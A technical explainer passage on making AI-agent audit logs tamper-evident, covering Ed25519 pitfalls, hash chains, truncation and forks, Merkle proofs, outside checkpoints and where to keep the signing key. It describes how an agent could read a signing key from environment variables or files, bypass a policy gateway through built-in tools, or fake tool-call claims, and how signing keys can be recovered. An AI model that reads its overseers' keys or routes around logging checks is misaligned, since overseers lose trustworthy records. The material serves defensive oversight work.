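In the toy version, the simplest such key is A = 1. Since 1ʰ is always 1, the right side of the check is R, whatever the record contains. A signature with S = 5 and R = 9 therefore passes for both the $4,000 refund and the $40 refund. The operator could show one version to the auditor and another to a court, and both would verify. Anyone else could also write valid records for that log, which would give the operator an excuse to disown any of them.

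Bernstein and colleagues knew about these keys but did not consider them a problem. That is reasonable if signers have no motive to weaken their own keys, but an operator under investigation may well have one. Grierson, Chalkias and colleagues (2023), in *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations*, say that no standard includes a check for such keys and few implementations make one. *PCM* requires the check and provides a test case with a forged signature. For an audit log, it would be enough to compare the public key with a short list of bad points when the operator registers it, as long as nobody can replace the key later.

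### Verifiers that disagree

Many libraries test a slightly different equation, in which they multiply both sides by 8:

```
8SB = 8R + 8hA
```

Multiplying by 8 turns every small-order point into zero, so the multiplied check ignores any small-order part that someone has added to R or A. RFC 8032 gives the multiplied check but also allows the plain one. Every signature that passes the plain check also passes the multiplied check, but a signer can craft signatures that pass only the multiplied check.

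The toy version has one such stray number, 22, which equals −1 and so gives 1 when squared. Suppose the signer publishes R = 15, which equals −8, instead of R = 8, and the hash again happens to be 5. In the plain check, the left side is 9 and the right side is 15 × 13⁵, which reduces to 14, so a plain verifier rejects the signature. A verifier that squares both sides, the toy equivalent of multiplying by 8, gets 12 on both sides and accepts it.

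Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020), in *Taming the many EdDSAs*, tested popular libraries on signatures of this kind and found that most did not follow the latest recommendations in the standards. In *ed25519 speccheck*, their set of twelve test cases, the Java library ed25519-java accepted seven cases and BouncyCastle accepted four. Dalek, a Rust library, accepted five with its ordinary check and one with its strict check, so two auditors using the same library could disagree about the same signature. Later releases may behave differently.

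These disagreements do not affect records from an honest signer. According to the documentation for the Zig programming language, its strict check never rejects a signature from the library's own signing function. A comment in the test code of the Go programming language (2021) describes such edge cases as "not security relevant in most contexts". Blockchains are an exception, because all participants have to agree on which transactions are valid.

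An audit log is another exception if the operator controls the signer. An operator that expects a dispute could sign the $4,000 refund with a crafted R, so that its own log viewer would accept the record but an outside expert's software might reject it. The operator could then cite the acceptance as evidence of honest logging and blame any rejection on corruption of the record. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on one exact check before the first record is signed. *PCM* specifies the plain equation, an S smaller than L and a properly encoded public key that is not of small order.

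Auditors can verify many signatures in a large log at once by giving each signature's equation a random weight and adding the weighted equations together. Chalkias and colleagues found that this batch check can disagree with checking signatures one at a time. With the plain equation, the verdict on a crafted signature can depend on the random weights, so an auditor who uses batches should either use the equation that multiplies both sides by 8 or check disputed records individually.

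### Signers that let the caller supply the public key

Signing uses the public key only as an input to h. Some libraries take the public key as a separate argument alongside the private key each time they sign. Grierson and colleagues found that this can reveal the private key.

The attacker asks for two signatures on the same record and supplies a different public key each time, neither of which has to match the private key. The nonce r depends on the prefix and the record, so it stays the same, but h changes with the public key. The attacker gets two signatures with the same R and can recover the secret scalar a by subtraction, as with a reused nonce.

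The attack does not reveal the prefix, so the attacker cannot compute the nonces the real signer would use, but can still forge signatures because the check accepts a signature made with any nonce r. An operator that still has the seed could re-sign a suspicious record and compare the signatures. A mismatch would show that the original did not come from the normal signing procedure, but not who made it.

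Grierson and colleagues listed 45 affected libraries, eight of which had fixes when they published. They thought most applications were probably safe because those applications do not expose the signing function to outsiders. An audit signer may be less safe, because its job is to sign records that other software sends it. Suppose the signer runs on a separate machine so that the agent cannot read the key, but the harness sends the public key with each record. An intruder who controls the harness can obtain the private key with only two requests, and can then sign records anywhere, even after losing access to the harness.

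The signer can store the public key with the private key or derive it again for every signature. Deriving it takes one more multiplication on the curve each time. Storing it avoids this work, but an attacker who can overwrite the stored copy can carry out the same attack.

### Fault attacks on the signer

Deterministic signing is also vulnerable to hardware errors. Suppose the signer signs the same record twice, and the second time an error changes h from 5 to 2 after the signer has computed R. The correct signature has S = 5 and the faulty one has S = 6, both with the same r, so subtraction again gives a = 7. An attacker who doesn't know the faulty h can still find a if the error changed only one bit, by trying each possible h and testing the resulting a against the public key.

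Attackers can cause such errors on purpose, for example by disturbing a chip's power supply. Grierson and colleagues cite work by Romailler and Pelissier in which a single fault revealed enough to sign arbitrary messages. They also describe attacks that only observe the chip. One attack on the WolfSSL library recovered secrets from the chip's electromagnetic emissions during SHA-512, using 4,000 measurements. Later researchers used machine learning to do it with one.

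Most of these attacks require physical access, so they are a minor concern for a signer in a well-run data centre whose only attackers are remote. They are a serious concern if the auditor gives the operator a sealed device containing a key the operator must not learn, because the operator then has physical access, plenty of time and a motive.

A memory error could have the same effect without an attacker. If the signer produces a faulty signature, the harness may detect the failure and request another signature for the same record. If both signatures are logged, a reader may be able to calculate the key. The signer should therefore check each signature before releasing it and discard any that fail.

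The signer can also mix fresh random bytes into the hash that produces r, so that a repeated request gets a new nonce. Verification stays the same because it doesn't depend on how the signer chose r. Brendel and colleagues mention a variant from the Signal Foundation that was designed to resist faults and side-channel attacks and whose verification is similar to the original's. Adding random bytes prevents byte-for-byte comparison with published signatures, unless the signer has a test mode that leaves them out.

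### Sizes and speeds

The seed and the public key are 32 bytes each, and a signature is 64 bytes, or 128 characters in hexadecimal. The busy agent with 480 records a day would produce about 11 megabytes of signatures a year.

Bernstein and colleagues measured 109,000 signatures and 71,000 verifications a second on a $390 four-core processor from around 2010. Their *Ed25519* web page gives 87,548 processor cycles for one signature and 273,364 for one verification, or 36 and 114 microseconds at the processor's speed of 2.4 GHz. Verifying signatures one at a time, four cores could check only about 35,000 a second, so the 71,000 figure appears to assume batch verification, which the designers' software did in groups of 64.

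Even without batching, one core of that old processor could check a year of the busy agent's signatures, all 175,200 of them, in 20 seconds. Speed is therefore rarely a reason to sign less often, unless each signing request must go to a slow device or across a network.

Josefsson and Liusvaara advise against signing large amounts of data at once. Signing requires two passes over the data, first to compute r and then h, so the signer has to hold all of it in memory or read it twice. This might be a problem for a whole day's log, but not for a record of a few kilobytes.

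### HMAC and ECDSA

HMAC is a simpler way to protect a record. It hashes the record together with a secret key to produce a short tag, which is 32 bytes long if the hash is SHA-256. To check the record, someone with the same key computes the tag again and compares the two. Computing a tag takes little more work than hashing the record, and there is no nonce to reuse.

However, anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also create one, because both use the same key. If the refund company gives its auditor the key, the auditor can write a record of a $40 refund with a valid tag. In a later dispute, each side can accuse the other of writing the record, and the tag cannot show who did. If the company keeps the key, the auditor has to take its word that the tags match. HMAC is adequate when one organisation writes and checks its own log and only wants to detect intruders. Even then, every machine that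 checks records has to store the key, so an intruder has more places to find it.

ECDSA with the P-256 curve, the option in Sharif's draft, is closer to Ed25519 because it has separate private and public keys. Its signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where r comes from the point that the nonce produces, and

```
s = (z + r·d) / k   (mod n)
```

Here z is a hash of the record, d is the private key, k is the nonce and n corresponds to L. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) works through an example with n = 23, z = 17, d = 6, k = 10 and r = 8, which gives s = 18. Replacing s with n − s = 23 − 18 = 5 also gives a valid signature. Anyone can therefore make a second valid signature for an existing record, unless the verifier accepts only one of the two values.

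In its basic form, ECDSA draws k at random for each signature. If the signer in this example reused k = 10 for a second record with z = 3, it would get s = 12. A reader could then calculate k = (17 − 3)/(18 − 12) = 10, and from that d = 6. Grierson and colleagues add that attackers have recovered keys from ECDSA signatures whose nonces were merely weak. Many ECDSA libraries now derive k from the record instead, but a verifier cannot tell whether a particular signer did.

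The two schemes also differ when two records have the same hash, which is called a collision. An ECDSA signature covers only the record's hash, so it would be valid for both records. Ed25519 hashes R together with the record, and an attacker cannot predict R before the signer produces it, so an ordinary collision does not help the attacker. A signer loses this protection if it signs only a hash of the record, as one section of Farley's version 01 specified. This is only a small advantage for a chained log, because nobody has found a practical collision for SHA-256, and the links in the hash chain would fail if someone did.

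| | HMAC-SHA-256 | Ed25519 | ECDSA P-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed to check a record | The secret key | The public key | The public key |
| Who can forge | Anyone who can check | Whoever can use the private key | Whoever can use the private key |
| Nonce | None | Derived from the record | Random in the basic scheme |
| Second valid signature without the key | No | No, if the verifier requires S < L | Yes, unless the verifier excludes it |
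| Size of tag or signature | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes, or about 70 in a common encoding |

Ed25519 is a better default than P-256 for a new audit log that outsiders will check, because a correct signer needs no randomness after generating the key. P-256 makes sense where the operator's hardware does not support Ed25519.

### What the signature leaves out

An Ed25519 signature depends only on the seed and the bytes of the record, not on the time of signing. If the signer signs record 3 at 15:08 on 5 October and signs the same bytes again the following March, it produces the same 64 bytes, so nobody can tell from the signature when it was made.

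Ed25519 signs each record independently, so the signatures protect the order of the records only if the signed bytes include a sequence number or a link to the previous record. Neither addition reveals whether someone has removed the last record.

Ed25519 signs true and false records the same way, with the same key. Because signing is deterministic, a thief who has a copy of the seed can backdate a record to July and give it the same signature the real signer would have given it then.

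## How chains and outside checkpoints expose deletion

Suppose each record in the refund log contained only a time, an action, a policy decision, a result and a signature, with no sequence number or hash of the previous record. The 03:00 intruder could hide the $4,000 refund by deleting its record instead of altering it. The signatures on the two remaining records would still be valid, and nothing in either record would refer to a third.

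### What numbers and links add

If the signed part of each record includes a sequence number, deleting record 2 leaves an obvious gap between records 1 and 3. The intruder cannot renumber record 3 to close the gap, because the signature covers the number.

The previous hash ties each record to one particular predecessor. Record 2 contains 5b2e…, the hash of record 1, and record 3 contains c41a…, the hash of record 2. A verifier hashes each record in turn and compares the result with the value stored in the next one. If record 2 is missing, the verifier compares the hash of record 1, 5b2e…, with the c41a… stored in record 3, and the two don't match.

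These links are useful even in a numbered log because numbers can repeat. For example, a signer restored from an old backup might issue a second record 2 with a valid signature. Only the link in record 3 shows which of the two came before it. The links also make the newest hash, called the log's head hash, depend on every earlier record. If the hash of record 3 is 7d08…, changing any byte in records 1 to 3 produces a different value.

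| Change to the log | Signatures only | Signatures and numbers | Signatures, numbers and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete record 1 | Unseen | Log starts at 2 | Log starts at 2; broken link |
| Delete record 2 | Unseen | Gap | Gap; broken link |
| Swap records 2 and 3 | Visible only from the times | Wrong order | Wrong order; broken links |
| Swap in a different signed record 2 | Unseen | Unseen | Broken link |
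| Delete record 3 | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

### Chains that anyone can recompute

Some logs link their records with hashes but don't sign them. *halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, writes each agent action as a line in a file. It converts the record, including the previous record's hash, to RFC 8785 form and hashes the result with SHA-256. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Anyone can check the chain without a key, and the documentation presents this as the point of the design.

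As with the chain in *Bounded Loops*, anyone who can write to a halo-record file can rebuild its chain. If the refund log were such a file, the intruder could change $4,000 to $40 in record 3 and recompute one hash. To remove record 2, the intruder would delete it, copy 5b2e… into record 3 as the previous hash and rehash record 3. Rehashing a year of the busy agent's records would take seconds.

The documentation says that an operator can delete a bad day and "re-seal the chain", but also that a chain the operator holds proves nobody edited or reordered the records. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* repeats the second claim, which is too strong because re-sealing hides an edit just as well as a deletion. In the package's demonstration, users delete a line and the report flags the loss, but the instructions do not have them re-seal the chain.

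Other developers describe this weakness more fully. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) present a program that screens AI-written plans for editing human genomes. They say its chained log detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but an administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes. NeuroSploit, an agent for authorised attempts to break into computer systems, has a similar log. Its developer, dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, rates it as only partly tamper-evident because nobody outside holds a copy of its hashes.

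Signing each record stops anyone without the key from rebuilding the chain after a deletion. An intruder who deletes record 2 would have to change the previous hash in record 3, which would invalidate record 3's signature. An HMAC chain has the same effect.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested an HMAC chain that stores people's decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Each entry's HMAC covers its number, its content and the previous entry's HMAC. Fernandez attacked ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

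- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an HMAC with random characters
- forging the first entry's HMAC and copying it into the second entry so that the link still matched

The verifier detected all 500 attempts. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of passing these checks, so the repetitions mainly test the code for bugs.

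### Cutting off the end

Removing the last of ten entries leaves nine that are still correctly linked, so the verifier would detect the deletion only if it got the expected number of entries from another source. Fernandez states that any deletion breaks the chain, but did not test cutting off the end of the log.

Signatures cannot reveal that record 3 is missing, because the refund log without it is exactly the log as it stood at 15:07, with two genuine records in the right order. More generally, Ali and colleagues explain that the first records of a valid chain, however many are kept, also form a valid chain. Recomputing the links in a shortened log therefore finds no error, so detecting truncation requires outside help. dos Santos lists truncation among the attacks that an agent's log should detect, but says that outside help is needed only to detect a complete rebuild of the chain.

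To remove an unwanted record, the intruder must also delete every record after it. If the agent kept working until 03:00, deleting the record of the $4,000 refund also removes twelve hours of later records, and someone may notice. The signer can make the loss easier to notice by signing an empty record every ten minutes while the agent is idle.

If the signer stores the latest record number and hash itself, it issues record 4 with a link to 7d08… when the agent next acts, and the missing record 3 becomes obvious. But if the signer reads the last line of the file to find out where it left off, it issues a new record 3 linked to record 2, which closes the gap with a valid signature. The signer should therefore keep the number and hash somewhere the intruder cannot write, and should refuse to continue if the file does not match them.

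### Two valid versions from one key

An operator that controls the signing key can also write two versions of record 3, one with a $4,000 refund and one with a $40 refund. Both have the number 3, the previous hash c41a… and a valid signature. The operator can add later records to each version, then give one log to the auditor and the other to a court. The two versions create a fork in the log, and showing different branches to different people is called equivocation, or a split view.

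Each branch passes every check on its own, so the fork becomes visible only when the auditor and the court compare their copies. The two signed versions of record 3 are strong evidence against the operator, because only someone with the key could have made them. An innocent fault, such as restoring the signer from a backup, can also produce a fork, so the evidence does not by itself prove intent.

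### Merkle trees

The auditor could guard against truncation and forks by keeping a copy of the entire log, but that copy would contain customers' data. Keeping only the head hash avoids this. However, proving that record 3 belongs to the chain then requires every later record up to the head, which could be thousands. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter.

Suppose the agent reads another order at 15:20, which becomes record 4. H1 to H4 are the hashes of the four records, and H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together:

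```
                 root = H(H12, H34)
                 /                \
       H12 = H(H1, H2)      H34 = H(H3, H4)
         /        \            /        \
       H1          H2        H3          H4
        |           |         |           |
    record 1   record 2   record 3   record 4
```

An auditor who already has the root wants to know whether the $4,000 refund is in the log. The company sends record 3, H4 and H12, and the auditor then:

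1. hashes record 3 to get H3
2. hashes H3 with H4 to get H34
3. hashes H12 with H34 and compares the result with the root

H4 and H12 form an inclusion proof. If the company had changed the amount to $40, step 1 would give a different hash and step 3 would fail. The auditor does not see the contents of the other three records.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. For the busy agent's 175,200 records a year, that is 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

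A consistency proof uses a similar calculation to show whether a log has only grown. When the log had two records, its root was H12. An auditor who kept that value needs only H34 to check that the four-record root contains the old tree unchanged. If the company had since altered record 2, it could not find a value for H34 that combined with H12 to give the four-record root.

Anyone who can write to the log can build a new tree over altered records, so these proofs are useful only if the auditor got the root from somewhere the intruder or operator cannot change.

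### What a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint contains the number of records in the log at a given moment and either the head hash or the Merkle root. Suppose the company sends its auditor "3 records, 7d08…" at 15:10. If the log later contains two records, someone has cut off the end. If it contains five, the auditor recomputes the hash of the third and compares it with 7d08…. A different value means the auditor is looking at a rewritten log or another branch.

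This works even if the attacker fully controls the log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, presents the argument as a game in which the attacker receives the whole log and may alter, insert, delete, reorder or truncate records, but cannot change a head hash kept elsewhere. To win, the attacker must produce a different log with the same head hash, which would require a hash collision. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) also includes the log's length in its checkpoints, so a shortened log fails the check immediately.

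An intruder without the key can still delete records made since the last checkpoint from the end of the log undetected, even if each one is signed. With hourly checkpoints, the busy agent could lose up to 20 records this way. Checkpoints also limit what a thief can rewrite with a stolen signing key, but they cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

A checkpoint also doesn't preserve the records. If the intruder wipes the disk, the company can tell from "3 records, 7d08…" that it has lost three records, but it needs a separate backup to recover their contents.

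The checkpoint must also be kept out of reach of the person the reader distrusts. halo-record sends only the count and head hash to an outside party, called a witness. It can also write them to a local file, which may help the operator detect an intruder but gives a customer no reason to trust the operator. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service. He told Help Net Security that most adopters so far were engineers and security researchers testing it.

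### Whom the reader has to trust

A timestamping authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard, receives a hash and returns a signed token containing that hash and the time. It never sees the records. If an operator obtains a token for the log's head hash at 15:10, it cannot later write a different log in March and claim that log existed at 15:10, unless the authority cooperates or someone has stolen the authority's key.

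The authority does not check whether one hash is consistent with another, so the operator can get tokens for both versions of record 3 and show each reader only one. The operator also usually stores the tokens. If they are next to the log, the intruder can delete the latest token together with the latest record, so someone else should keep copies.

A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree. The company could add its checkpoints to an existing transparency log or run its own audit log as one. Mih (2026) proposes running the audit log this way in an Internet-Draft, where each entry is typically the hash of a signed record. The *tlog checkpoint* specification for such logs forbids a log's operator from signing two inconsistent checkpoints. A dishonest operator could still sign them, but anyone who obtains both can prove the violation.

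Witnesses make this kind of fork harder. A witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the checkpoints the witness signed before, as Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains. The example checkpoint in *tlog cosignature* lists the log's name, its size of 20,852,163 entries, the root hash, the log's signature and one witness's signature.

Readers should require signatures from more than half of the witnesses, because each witness can vouch only for the checkpoints it has received. Suppose there are three witnesses and the reader requires two signatures. To get two conflicting versions of the records accepted, the operator needs four signatures, so at least one witness must sign both versions. An honest witness would refuse. If one signature were enough, the operator could show each version to a different honest witness, and neither would notice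 the conflict.

An auditor also has to check the inclusion proof, because a log's promise to include a checkpoint does not show that the log did so. In Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, a browser usually accepts a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that clients of newer transparency logs check the inclusion proof itself.

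Public witnesses were still at an early stage in April 2026, when Transparency.dev listed test witnesses and was preparing its production witness. Checkpoint signatures may also have to stay convincing for decades. *tlog checkpoint* now recommends ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the extra data is minor at one checkpoint an hour.

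The company could instead put the checkpoint on a public blockchain, which many computers copy and extend under shared rules. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that does this. Readers then have to trust that the blockchain stays available and that nobody can reverse its older entries, instead of trusting a particular log operator or timestamping authority.

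| | Timestamping authority | Transparency log with witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader must trust | The authority's honesty and its key | That too few witnesses collude to approve two versions | That the blockchain stays available and its older entries are final |
| What the parties must settle beforehand | Which authority | Which log and which witnesses | Which contract and account |
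| Exposes a truncated log | If the latest token survives | Back to the last checkpoint | Back to the last checkpoint |
| Exposes a fork | No | Yes, within one named log | Yes, within one account |

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that only the blockchain needs no agreement in advance. This is true of the blockchain itself, but their procedure requires the operator to publish which contract and account it uses. Otherwise, the operator could put the $4,000 version under one account and the $40 version under another, then name whichever suited it. A witness has the same limitation, because it compares checkpoints only within one log. An operator that secretly runs a second log under another name can get an honest witness to sign checkpoints from both.

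In their comparison, they also treat a transparency log's operator as the party to trust, although independent witnesses reduce that dependence. They accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where both sides have agreed on an auditor. For the refund company, emailing the record count and head hash to its auditor every hour would give much of the protection, if the auditor keeps the emails and checks the log against them.

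### How Agent Flight Recorder performed

The Agent Flight Recorder prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call, writes an event in deterministic CBOR and includes the previous event's hash. In the main tests, every 100 events formed a batch, or epoch. The recorder builds a Merkle tree over each epoch and combines its root M with the result for the previous epoch:

```
R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))
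```

It then puts R(t) on the blockchain with a pointer to the previous epoch, so removing a complete epoch breaks the sequence of R values. The design includes a signature on each blockchain transaction but not on each event.

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 synthetic events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. To simulate a fork, they recorded a second branch separately and compared its epochs with the values on the blockchain.

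| Attack | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected deletions at nine of the ten positions (90%), with no false alarms. It missed the deletion of the last event because no later event contained its hash.

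These results almost certainly assume an attacker who doesn't recompute hashes, though the paper doesn't say so directly. Because the chain has no key, an attacker could have edited an event, recomputed every later hash, and escaped detection at all ten positions. The chain would then have scored 0% instead of 90%.

The same problem affects the Merkle result. The verifier detected a change to the last event because the event no longer matched the hash stored in its epoch's tree. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls the machine and could rebuild the tree too, unless it is stored elsewhere. Against such an attacker, only the results in the table's last column would be likely to hold.

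Even the results in that column benefit from the number of events tested. Because 10,000 is a multiple of 100, every event belonged to a complete epoch. With 10,050 events, the last 50 would not yet have been in a tree, and an attacker could have cut them off. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a break-in requires copies kept off the machine.

The prototype's trees also leave a small ambiguity, because if the number of events is not a power of two, the prototype repeats the last one to fill the tree. Records 1, 2 and 3 therefore have the same root as records 1, 2, 3 and a second copy of 3, so the root is the same whether the log contains the $4,000 refund once or twice. The repeated sequence number would reveal the copy, and including the number of records in the checkpoint would remove the ambiguity.

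### What the protection costs

The researchers also measured recording time and storage for 10,000 events:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured event in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

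The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper reports the totals as what the system "adds". On 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs, the median time per event rose by about 14 microseconds, from 2.4 microseconds.

The 99th-percentile values are much larger because the recorder closes an epoch at every hundredth event. Preparing and signing the blockchain transaction took up to about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it. This would barely slow a refund agent, since a single call to a payment provider usually takes longer.

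Blockchain fees matter more. Each transaction used 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation, on average over 100 transactions on a test network. The researchers converted this to dollars at assumed prices, both for Ethereum itself and for a layer 2, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. For 100,000 events at one per second, they estimated:

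| Events per epoch | Longest wait for a checkpoint | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An agent that acts every three minutes would take five hours to fill an epoch of 100 events, so anchoring at fixed time intervals makes more sense. At the same assumed prices, hourly checkpoints would cost about $20 a year on a layer 2 and about $60,000 on Ethereum. These figures are rough because gas prices fluctuate.

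If something goes wrong, an operator that controls the schedule can hold back a checkpoint, rewrite the records, sign them with its own key and then anchor the new version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outsider watch for delays. The refund company's auditor should therefore expect a checkpoint every hour and ask about any that comes late. Even when checkpoints arrive on time, the operator has up to an hour to change its records before they are anchored.

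## Where the signing key can be kept

Between two checkpoints, only the signing key stops someone with write access from rewriting the newest records. How well it does this depends on key custody (where the key is, who can read it and who can have records signed with it). Reading a key and using it are separate permissions, so a chip can hold a key that nobody can copy and still sign for any program that requests a signature.

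### In the process that runs the agent

Signet, an open-source tool, signs an agent's tool calls with Ed25519 and takes three lines of code to add. In its sample program, the software that connects the agent to its tools generates a key pair and gives the private key to a wrapper, which signs each request before forwarding it. The tool servers need no changes, but the private key is in the memory of the program that runs the agent.

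Whether a key held in memory is exposed depends on what the agent can do. A model that only produces text cannot read memory, and *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) relies on this. In the paper's system, NabaOS, the harness carries out each tool call and writes a receipt with an HMAC tag. The model gets the receipt's identifier but never the key, so if it claims to have searched a mailbox when it didn't, it cannot produce a matching receipt.

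A refund agent with only two fixed tools, for looking up orders and paying refunds, would be in the same position. But if it also has a shell under the harness's user account, it can search the harness's files, settings and possibly memory for the key. Basu acknowledges that anyone who obtains the key can forge receipts, and leaves protecting it to standard key management.

NabaOS's tag also doesn't protect the number of results in a receipt, although Basu writes that changing that number would invalidate the tag. The formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the hashes of the input and output, and the time, so someone could change "3 emails" to "5 emails" without the key. A reader would notice only by comparing the receipt with the original output.

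Many programs read their secrets from environment variables, settings that a process normally passes to every process it starts. If the harness gets its signing key this way and doesn't remove the variable before running the agent's commands, the agent can print the key with `env`.

### In a file under the agent's user account

Signet's command-line version keeps its keys in `~/.signet/keys/`, a folder in the user's home directory, with permissions of 0600. A directory listing shows a file with these permissions like this (the names are invented):

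```
-rw-------  1  refunds  staff  32  Oct 5 09:00  signing.key
```

The account `refunds` can read and write the file, and the dashes mean other ordinary accounts can do neither. The operating system checks which account a process runs under, not which program it is or what it will do with the file. If the signer and the agent both run as `refunds`, a shell command from the agent can copy the key as easily as the signer can load it.

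Attackers already exploit this. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malicious code also used AI tools installed on those machines to search for secrets. A sandbox that hides the key folder from the agent would help, but the protection would then come from the sandbox, not the file permissions.

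Signet encrypts its key files by default. It turns a passphrase into an encryption key with Argon2id, a deliberately slow procedure that makes guessing expensive, and encrypts the signing key with that. Someone who steals a backup of the folder then also has to guess the passphrase. Against an agent in the same account, the benefit depends on how Signet gets the passphrase:

| Signet's setting | Can it sign unattended? | Can an agent in the same account get the key? |
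|---|---|---|
| A person types the passphrase | No | Only by capturing the passphrase or the unlocked key |
| An environment variable contains the passphrase | Yes | Yes, if its commands can read the variable |
| No encryption | Yes | Yes, by reading the file |

Signet offers the last two settings for automated builds, where nobody is present to type the passphrase. Most agents that work for hours also run unattended. Typing the passphrase isn't fully safe either, because an agent that can edit the account's start-up files can make the command `signet` run a different program that records the passphrase the next time someone enters it.

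### Under a separate account on the same machine

The signer can run under its own account, so that file permissions keep the agent from reading the key. *Mediator Receipts* describes this arrangement for Pipelock, a program that the paper's author, Waldrep, develops. The agent sends its requests through Pipelock, which checks them against a policy and signs a receipt for each decision. A malicious web page may still trick the agent into requesting a $4,000 refund, but the agent cannot forge a receipt showing that Pipelock blocked the request.

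Pipelock cannot create this separation by itself. If the operator starts it under the agent's account, Waldrep says, the receipts are worth no more than ones the agent signed itself. The operator has to give Pipelock a separate Linux account, container group or virtual machine, and make sure the agent's traffic cannot bypass it.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a similar proxy that starts each tool server itself, passes messages between the server and the harness, and signs a receipt for every call. Before starting a server, the proxy removes the signing key from the environment the server would inherit. In a test of 40 calls, including ten in which the server crashed, Maxwell found no key in any server's environment.

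The proxy can read its key from a file or an environment variable. Maxwell warns that other processes under the same account can read the file, and requires a dedicated account or container wherever untrusted code runs on the machine. The environment variable needs the same precaution because, on Linux, a process can normally read the environment that another process in its account started with. The harness also launches the proxy, so unless the operator arranges otherwise, both run under one account and the harness has the key before the proxy does. Maxwell's leak test covered the tool servers but not the harness or the agent.

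An administrator of the machine can read any account's files, inspect the signer's memory or replace the signer with another program. A separate account therefore protects the key only if the agent cannot become an administrator. Coding agents often can, because developers let them run `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator, without a password. Permission to control Docker, a program for running containers, usually gives an agent the same access.

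### On a gateway the agent cannot log in to

Moving the signer to another machine removes this weakness, because administrator rights on the agent's machine don't extend to the other one. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. The harness submits each tool call to the gateway, which identifies the user behind it, applies a policy, adds the decision to a hash-chained log and returns "allow" or "deny".

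The gateway sees only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies:

- a program that checks the runtime's configuration for overlapping tools
- a closed network whose only exit is the gateway
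- a credential broker, which keeps passwords on the gateway and inserts them into a call only after approving it

The credential broker suits the refund agent best. If only the gateway has the payment provider's password, the agent cannot find it on its own machine, and a script that calls the provider directly fails.

The delay should be small. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. That figure appears to leave out the network trip to the gateway, but the model calls in the same tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

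aiAuthZ would need one change to produce evidence for outsiders. It hashes its log entries but does not sign them, and it protects its receipts with HMAC instead of a signature. An Ed25519 key on the gateway would solve both problems.

A gateway administrator can still copy the key, and the operator usually appoints that administrator. The operator can at least choose someone who has no access to the agent's machine or the log storage, so that rewriting a record takes two people.

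### In a cloud key service

A device or service can use a non-exportable key, but nobody can copy the key out of it. Cloud providers offer such keys as a service. The signer sends the record with its login credentials, and the service checks that the signer's account may use the key, then returns the signature.

AWS (2025) added Ed25519 to its Key Management Service (KMS) in November 2025. AWS's *Key spec reference* states that the private key never leaves KMS unencrypted, while the public key can be downloaded. This applies to keys that KMS keeps. KMS can also generate Ed25519 "data key pairs", but these are the wrong choice for an audit log because KMS gives the private key to the caller.

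KMS also has two Ed25519 signing modes, which produce incompatible signatures. `ED25519_SHA_512` is the plain scheme that Farley's and Sahu's formats use, and it requires sending AWS the raw record. `ED25519_PH_SHA_512` accepts a hash of the record and hashes that again. A developer who chooses it to avoid sending customers' data to AWS will get signatures that an ordinary Ed25519 verifier rejects. It is better to hash the sensitive fields when composing the record and then sign it in the plain mode.

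Software on a cloud machine commonly gets its credentials from a local address that any process on the machine can query. If the agent and the signer share a machine, the agent may be able to use the signer's credentials to request signatures, even though it cannot read the key. The signer should run on its own machine, with an identity that nothing else uses.

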